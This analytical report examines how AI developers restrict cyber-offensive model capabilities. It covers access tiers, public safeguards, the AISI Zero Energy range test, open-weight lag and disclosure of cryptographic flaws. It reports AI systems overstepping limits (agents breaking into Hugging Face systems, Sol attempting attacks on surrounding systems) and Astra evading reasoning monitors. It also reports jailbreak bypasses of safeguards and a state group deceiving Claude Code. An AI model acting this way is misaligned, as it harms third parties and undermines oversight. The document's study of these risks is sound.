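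### Small and foreign defenders

O'Shei, a software developer and teacher, argues that vetting protects companies that can afford "high-tier compliance contracts" while leaving out the volunteers who maintain the open-source code those companies use. The criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber, the model he was writing about, because individuals cannot apply for access. It fits Anthropic's programme less well, because a volunteer maintainer can get Mythos through Defense Access. That tier permits users to confirm and repair flaws, which is most of what a maintainer needs.

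Both companies have also offered support to defenders. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for organisations that help secure open-source software. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, which gives open-source projects free scans and sends engineers as well as models to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. The engineers may be more useful than credits to a water utility with no security staff. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

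Foreign defenders can apply for access or buy products from partners that operate around the world, but their access depends on American decisions that they cannot easily challenge. In June, a letter from the Commerce Secretary cut it off. The top tier poses another problem for foreign governments because US officials help review applications. If a German team wanted to use Mythos to test Germany's power grid, it would have to explain its work in the application. That would tell the US government which parts of the grid Germany was worried about, though a close ally might accept this.

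## Public models with cyber safeguards

People without verified access can still use versions of the same models. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 November 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with standard safeguards. The model can take over a hardened company network when those safeguards are off.

### One model under two names

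Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to all users because the model has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable and Mythos cost the same, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. They also perform similarly on work that the safeguards mostly don't affect. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

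The same comparison gives cybersecurity scores for Mythos but none for Fable. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. One in six of the confirmed bugs it found for an unnamed security firm had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. Without a score for Fable on the same tasks, the comparison doesn't show how much of this skill remains available to the public.

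Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Fable model, only nine weeks after ruling out a public release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic called Fable 5 more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, so the case for releasing it rested on the new safeguards.

The public can use the model, but only part of its cyber capability. A Harrow Freight programmer with a Fable subscription can have it rewrite the faulty document-conversion program, but if the programmer asks for an exploit, Anthropic's filters should intervene. A penetration tester with Red Team Access can send the same request to the same underlying model and get the exploit.

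### How the safeguards work

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests, such as a request to write an attack on a named company. OpenAI tests these refusals with a set of jailbreak attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

That is a big improvement, but it would not be enough without other protections. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This only roughly illustrates why OpenAI adds further checks, because real attempts are not independent and ordinary users are not trying to get past the refusals.

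The next layer consists of classifiers that screen requests and answers for signs of harmful work. Some of OpenAI's also examine the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. When Fable 5.2's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, Claude Opus 4.8 normally answers it instead, as with Fable 5, but developers who use Fable through its programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves.

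Both companies also monitor accounts, since a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to an attack. OpenAI looks for abuse across conversations and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is building a system that would check conversations stored on a business customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without Anthropic keeping their conversations, which leaves it less to examine if something goes wrong.

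The safeguards mostly block offensive security work. Pogorelec gives penetration testing and exploit generation as examples for Fable. At its September launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra allowed secure code review but not exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Allowing review but blocking exploit creation is sensible, because attackers have historically exploited only a small share of known flaws. However, an attacker can still submit somebody else's open-source code for review and learn where the flaws are.

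Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that researchers have bypassed such safeguards, including Fable 5's in June.

### The cost to honest users

Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so it could release the model quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

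Even if safeguards rarely trigger, most of the people they interrupt can be honest. Suppose Fable has a million sessions in a day, 100 of them malicious, and the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions. Even if the 40,000 interrupted sessions include all 100 malicious ones, more than 99% of the interruptions affect people who meant no harm. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar wherever attackers are a tiny minority of users.

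In early tests across Anthropic's chat, coding and office-work products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the filters have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. But looser filters would also block fewer requests, so to check this, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

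Better filters also cannot help every honest user. If Harrow's programmer asks Fable to fix a crash and the classifier wrongly flags the request as an attack, Anthropic can improve the classifier. But Harrow's security staff need verified access if they want an exploit to test their own server. The classifier may correctly identify their request and still block it, because it cannot confirm that they own the server.

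OpenAI's safeguards can interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. For example, a company that uses Astra to process invoices overnight might find in the morning that a safety check had stopped the job. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

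### What OpenAI's August figures measure

OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests, such as building exploit chains, bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights, provides the clearest published figures on how much safeguards restrict models. According to The Stack, the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, compared with 2.0% for Sol with Daybreak Blue and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Approval for Blue made almost no difference to Sol's completion rate.

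OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to be better at some specialised work and to refuse less. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* is therefore only partly right to present the result as evidence that the Cyber model is significantly more capable of malicious tasks than Sol. Refusals and failed attempts both count as not completing a request, so Sol might be well able to solve the same underlying problems despite its 1.5% completion rate.

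The completion rate also doesn't measure how well the public model resists someone determined to get past its safeguards. That takes a different test, like the jailbreak set on which Sol refused only 59% of attempts. The rate doesn't measure harm either, since a completed request might produce an exploit for an obscure program that nobody runs, and a refused one might have come from the program's own maintainer. The figures are good evidence that Sol normally declines this kind of work, but they don't reliably show what a skilled attacker could get from it.

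### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute measured what the models could do with the safeguards off and published its results on 1 December 2026. Its simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the US security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security architecture.

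The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration, and research and development. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The institute planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with common hacking tools but no internet access and no login to the company's systems. Its goal was to gain control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. The institute gave the model no further instructions.

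| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, the difference between the models is striking, since OpenAI had released Sol only in July. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

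The institute found the two Astra models' methods as notable as their scores. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. In August, experts were still telling CyberScoop that AI systems needed substantial human guidance to find and exploit flaws, but that is no longer true for a network like Zero Energy.

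A misconfigured router gave the models a better start than the institute had intended. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. The institute considers the result equivalent to an attack by someone who already has a foothold. As in the test of Mythos on classified systems, the models may have skipped the hardest part for an outsider. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

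The network also had automated protection, but no security team or defending AI investigated alarms or shut the intruder out. A run of 15 hours would give a real security team time to notice something, though many companies have nobody watching at night. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, provides some evidence on this point. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were almost level in evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Zero Energy therefore left out the area where Irregular found hardly any progress.

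Other conditions made the attack easier. The institute had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards. The goal was only to gain control, whereas an attacker who wants Harrow's customer records would still have to find them and copy them out.

The network may have been harder to break into than a real company's in some ways, because it had no employees for the model to deceive, no cloud services and no forgotten old machines, which give attackers extra ways in. The institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", and it did not measure how much further a human expert could get with the model's help.

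Thesis9 objects to the popular comparison of the five months people spent building the range with the five hours of the quickest attack, because building a network is a different job from breaking into it and nobody timed a human team on the attack. The median cost of $168 a run is more informative, because at that price a criminal with unrestricted access could afford to attack a hundred companies even if most of the attacks failed. But the institute had switched off the safeguards that apply to public users, so the test does not show that a customer could do the same.

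### The "Critical" rating and the release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so. The company had said in early August that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

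OpenAI's evidence for the rating included tests against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an exploit chain that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that turned an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, choosing recent ones because the model might have seen older ones in training. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days.

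Irregular agreed that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. This conflicts with OpenAI's account, though "hardened" has no agreed definition and the two may be using it differently. A model qualifies for the rating if it can either carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target or develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. The Zero Energy result supports the first, because the models devised a full attack on a well-protected network from one instruction. It is weaker evidence for the second, because it involved one simulated network rather than many real ones. Since either condition is enough, the rating seems justified.

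OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model rated "Critical", but require stronger safeguards both during development and before anyone else can use the model. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen those safeguards, then judged that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue users later. At the end of November, most Blue users could still use Astra only with standard safeguards.

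Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said at a press briefing that the model's capabilities would help defenders fix serious weaknesses but could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards. For that reason, OpenAI held back the offensive functions. It could then sell the model for programming, research and office work, which most customers want it for, without giving all of them a tool for breaking into networks.

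OpenAI was also guarding against the risk that its models would attack systems without a malicious customer directing them. During an earlier security test, its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks as a result. It later tested whether a model facing a very hard security task would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised.

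OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a weakness in those monitors. Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found this in tests that pushed the model to misbehave, and otherwise considered Astra better behaved than Sol. But monitoring a model's reasoning is less dependable if the model can control what it writes there.

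OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, again with a "Critical" rating. According to Thesis9, the released version had tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help than the one the institute had tested, and OpenAI required extra vetting for broader access.

### How far this counts as a restriction

Releasing a model publicly with safeguards is a weaker restriction than Project Glasswing was, even if the filters are very good. Glasswing limited who could use Mythos Preview, so a criminal outside the project needed an accomplice or a stolen account to send it any request. With a Fable subscription, a criminal can keep sending requests, and Anthropic has to recognise the harmful ones.

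The two arrangements also fail differently. A handful of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. If somebody publishes a reliable way past a public model's safeguards, thousands of people could use it before the developer responds. A public weakness is easier to notice, though, and the developer can fix it for everyone at once because the model runs on servers the developer controls, which wouldn't be possible if the model's weights were already on other people's computers.

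The safeguards are still a real restriction, because most people who want to misuse a model are not experts in defeating them. OpenAI's August figures suggest that a plain request for advanced offensive work nearly always fails. Someone who can defeat the safeguards must also evade account monitoring, perhaps for many hours if the attack resembles the one on Zero Energy. The protection is much less certain against a patient, well-funded team with many accounts, which a few refusals would barely slow down.

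There is better evidence that these models are dangerous than that their safeguards work. A government institute has independently shown what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without safeguards. Most of the published figures on the safeguards come from the companies that sell the models, and they measure how the safeguards handle normal requests or the company's own collection of jailbreaks. An equally thorough test of the safeguards would give outside experts the public version, a realistic budget and several weeks to make it attack a network like Zero Energy. If the experts failed, there would be a much stronger case for calling the capability restricted.

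Developers can also change how much of a model's capability the public can use without changing who has access. If looser filters caused some of the 60% drop in Fable's cybersecurity blocks, then in November Anthropic let every subscriber use slightly more of Mythos's cyber capabilities without having to apply.

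## How soon other developers and open-weight models catch up

A developer can restrict only its own models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Glasswing's members so that defenders could start securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available", but it could not control when that would happen. A second restricted model would not help Harrow Freight's attacker, but once a rival offers an equally capable model on looser terms, the attacker can use that one instead.

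According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, once a rival developer publishes its model's weights, it can no longer monitor requests, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, because other people already have copies. When Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would be unable to control how people used or changed the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

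Open-weight models also help defenders, who can keep confidential data on their own machines and use a model that no provider can withdraw. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on US frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

### How quickly OpenAI matched Mythos Preview

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute tested both models and published the scores in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The tests included narrow tasks, each of which covers a single skill, such as web exploitation, in a self-contained set-up. The institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which the institute estimated would take an expert at least eight hours each. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time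 on five of them, and on the sixth as well once the institute removed the token limit.

Both models were therefore near the limit of what the narrow tasks can measure. The institute's two cyber ranges showed a clearer difference between them. The institute tested Mythos Preview twice because Anthropic supplied a newer version after the first evaluation.

| Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version |
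|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Claims in the spring that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview were often based on tests of Mythos Preview's first version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing's members received the stronger one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the stronger Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was probably the better model, but the intervals overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

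Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, anyone could buy access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable as the first Mythos Preview, at least for requests that its safety filters let through. By 23 June, eleven weeks after the launch, OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). This ended Anthropic's lead, but the public did not gain the same capability because only vetted users could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

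### How to calculate a lag

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. Analysts usually measure this lag as the number of months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

Suppose the best closed model scored 140 on 1 January, a better one scored 146 on 1 March, and an open-weight model released on 1 September scores 143. A straight line between the two closed scores crosses 143 around 1 February, which puts the open model seven months behind. Counting only models that existed gives six months, because the first closed model to score at least 143 came out on 1 March. If the open model's score could be off by three points in either direction, the straight-line method gives a lag of six to eight months.

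Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for October 2026. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so by that estimate it matched the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

As of June, the benchmarks in the index mostly measured how well a model builds exploits, and only one concerned defence. They included:

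- **CyberGym**, in which the model gets descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities and has to write code that triggers a crash;
- **ExploitGym**, in which it has to turn 898 known vulnerabilities in browsers, the Linux kernel and other programs into working exploits;
- **ExploitBench**, which covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and gives partial credit for each step towards a full exploit;
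- the AI Security Institute's narrow tasks and cyber ranges.

Combining the benchmarks requires some judgement. Some of ExploitGym's vulnerabilities cannot lead to a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It also suspected that CyberGym was essentially saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show no lag on CyberGym but a lag on ExploitBench. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

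### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag is smaller for general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was 3.4 months behind. It uses general benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
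| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, July | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The kind of test explains much of the difference. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, has a lag estimate from each of the three kinds. It matched models from four months earlier on the institute's narrow cyber tasks, and on the ranges it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Its lag on the ranges, which simulate long attacks, is roughly double its lag on a general test. The institute treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges but many narrow tasks.

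A general estimate can help a business choose a model, but a cyber estimate is more useful to a government that wants to know how long a restriction on hacking skills will last. Cyber estimates can go out of date quickly. After Epoch AI published its estimate in October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. If Kimi is better than GLM-5.3 at security work, Epoch AI's figure may already be too high.

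Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train for these tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Some of the institute's tests are private, so its results are harder to inflate this way.

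A model a few months behind the frontier can be much less capable. The institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a model six months behind can complete tasks only about 40% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

### Government tests of Chinese models

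In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights later that month, and TechInformed confirms that it released them. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest step, an exploit that runs any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models reached it on 20 of them on average.

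Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had done the same, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Completing the range had been one of Mythos Preview's notable achievements three months earlier.

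These results count against the argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). Uren was right in late June that freely available models had closed much of the gap, but in July the best of them still could not produce the full browser exploits that the strongest US models could. That difference matters to the debate because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at exploitation.

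GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. In September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. If it had completed those three every time, its average would have been 23%, so its actual average was probably lower. On Irregular's benchmark, Epoch AI lists averages of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Unless Irregular has changed the scenarios, GLM-5.3 was still behind both.

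The results can also make a model look more skilled than it is. In a separate test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on a version of the code it remembered from training. Comparing a program with a remembered clean copy is much easier than spotting a flaw in unfamiliar software. Closed models do this too, so it may not much affect the gap between open-weight and closed models. But GLM-5.3 might do worse on the defence ministry's own programs than on FreeBSD or Firefox.

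Safeguards also affect how useful these models are to criminals. The institutes had switched them off on the US models, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the other tests also found weak safeguards. For someone without approved access, an open-weight model six months behind may already be more useful for an attack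 than the public version of a frontier model.

Open-weight models may also be cheaper to use. The AI Security Institute estimates that a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got much less far.

### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

Shortly after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested whether much cheaper models could find the same flaws. It isolated the code containing the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small open-weight models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tried, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading example. Another small model identified the core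 of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

AISLE made the models' task much easier by extracting the relevant code for them. Suppose Harrow's document-conversion program contains 2,000 passages of code, one of them faulty. A cheap model flags the faulty passage 90% of the time, but it also wrongly flags 5% of sound passages. A tester who gives it only the faulty passage will think it is excellent. If Harrow's staff run it on the whole program, it will probably flag the faulty passage, but also about 100 sound ones, and someone will have to check them all. A flaw can also depend on two distant parts of a program, such as one that accepts a file size and another that uses it without checking. Such a flaw is much easier to find for a model given both parts side by side than for one that has to find the connection itself.

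AISLE answered part of this objection with a second test, reported in *System Over Model*. Small models scanned an entire codebase without being told where to look and repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE already knew about that flaw, so the new FreeBSD bugs it reported, which maintainers confirmed, are better evidence. AISLE argues, in a line quoted by The Decoder, that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more than a brilliant one who has to guess where to look. This is plausible for an organisation that has the resources to check the models' findings.

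A model that can write an exploit does some of that checking itself, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, and that earlier models were already good at the search itself. Some of the surge in discoveries may also have come from Glasswing's usage credits, which paid for more searching. AISLE did not show that small models could build the exploits, and The Decoder notes that AISLE's work and a similar replication both left open whether Mythos was still ahead at building them. The evidence therefore supports the experts' letter in June more strongly on finding flaws than on exploiting them.

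### Attacks with models that anyone can get

Security researchers worried in June that GLM-5.2 could make attacks much cheaper to automate, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The most detailed evidence for this worry is a controlled experiment from October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser through its patch gap, the time between Mozilla publishing a fix in its source code and users receiving it.

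The model read the published fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and built a web page that exploited one of them. When a Firefox user opened the page, the page read a file from the user's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the user clicking anything else. This worked against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, but the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

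The $1,000 figure leaves out a lot of preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building an offline test environment, and they spent a similar amount on Chrome without producing a successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla repaired on 27 October. An amateur starting from nothing would have had a much harder time than the $1,000 figure suggests, but one who obtained a ready-made set-up would not have to pay for that preparation. Members of Glasswing and Daybreak also produce more fixes, which gives attackers more to read. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them.

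The best-known real attack carried out with AI involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers told the model that they were testing security for a legitimate company and split the work into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The company discovered the campaign because it could see the requests, and it then banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have seen the requests, cut off access or warned the victims. A lack of reported attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence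 that there have been few.

### What could shorten the gap

Developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many requests and training their own model to produce similar answers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign developers of doing this without permission, but said the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

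The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because safeguards on public US models block most exploit requests, and a developer cannot copy answers that the model does not give. If so, restricting Mythos to approved users would slow imitators as well as attackers. But *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that the memorandum's claim was already no longer reliably true, citing the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.1. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking skill emerged during the later stages of its training. If general training in coding and reasoning produces that skill, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview, blocking exploit requests will only delay imitators.

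Anyone who stole the weights of a frontier model would catch up immediately, needing only the computers to run it. The April leak of Mythos Preview apparently did not expose the weights. Published lag estimates would not reflect a secret theft, because they count only released models.

### What could lengthen it

A shortage of chips could hold Chinese developers back. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed to compete at the frontier.

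As long as closed developers keep improving, a company's lag behind them grows between its model releases. If a chip shortage forced the company to release a model once a year instead of every six months, its lag would grow by up to twelve months between releases instead of six.

A chip shortage would probably slow all the Chinese developers, but American companies could also publish weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. A shortage might delay the next Kimi model, but people would keep the weights they have already downloaded and could still use GLM-5.3 against unpatched servers.

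### Anthropic's June forecast

In June 2026 Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models in six to twelve months. Closed models caught up sooner. GPT-5.5-Cyber overtook Mythos 5 on key benchmarks by the end of that month, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which later took over Zero Energy.

The forecast may also have been too slow for open-weight models, depending on what counts as comparable. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September, less than four months after the forecast, that such models "have now arrived". They meant that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. The Firefox experiment showed this a month later, but GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and in Irregular's scenarios, and Epoch AI's index put it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

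Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in April, so closed models following the trend would have reached its level in November 2026. Open-weight models six or seven months behind them would reach it in May or June 2027, at the end of Anthropic's range. The confidence interval on the seven-month lead is wide, so the date could be as early as January or as late as December 2027.

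That estimate is probably too late, because open-weight models have recently been improving faster than the old trend. Between June and August, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 54.4%, although Z.ai ran the second test itself. Ament and colleagues noted that early results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested it might be even stronger. An open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview in early 2027 would fit both the recent pace and Anthropic's forecast.

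## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed first to governments

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They do not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

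The public could not use these models, and the two companies and the government were deciding who could learn what the models had found. In the earlier cases, companies and governments were controlling access to the model itself.

### What the cryptography does

When a customer opens Harrow Freight's website, the browser shows a small padlock. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, explains that the padlock means the device is setting up a secure connection, which makes data unreadable to anyone who intercepts it. The browser and Harrow's server first have to agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one common method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and another method uses the mathematics of elliptic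 curves.

Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove who sent something and that nobody has altered it. Software makers sign their updates so that computers can reject fakes. If a foreign intelligence service could forge the signature of a supplier that the defence ministry trusts, it could much more easily slip a malicious update onto the ministry's classified network.

Nobody has proved that the calculations behind public-key encryption are hard to reverse. Engineers trust them because experts have tried for decades to reverse them and failed. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break public-key encryption because the encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions.

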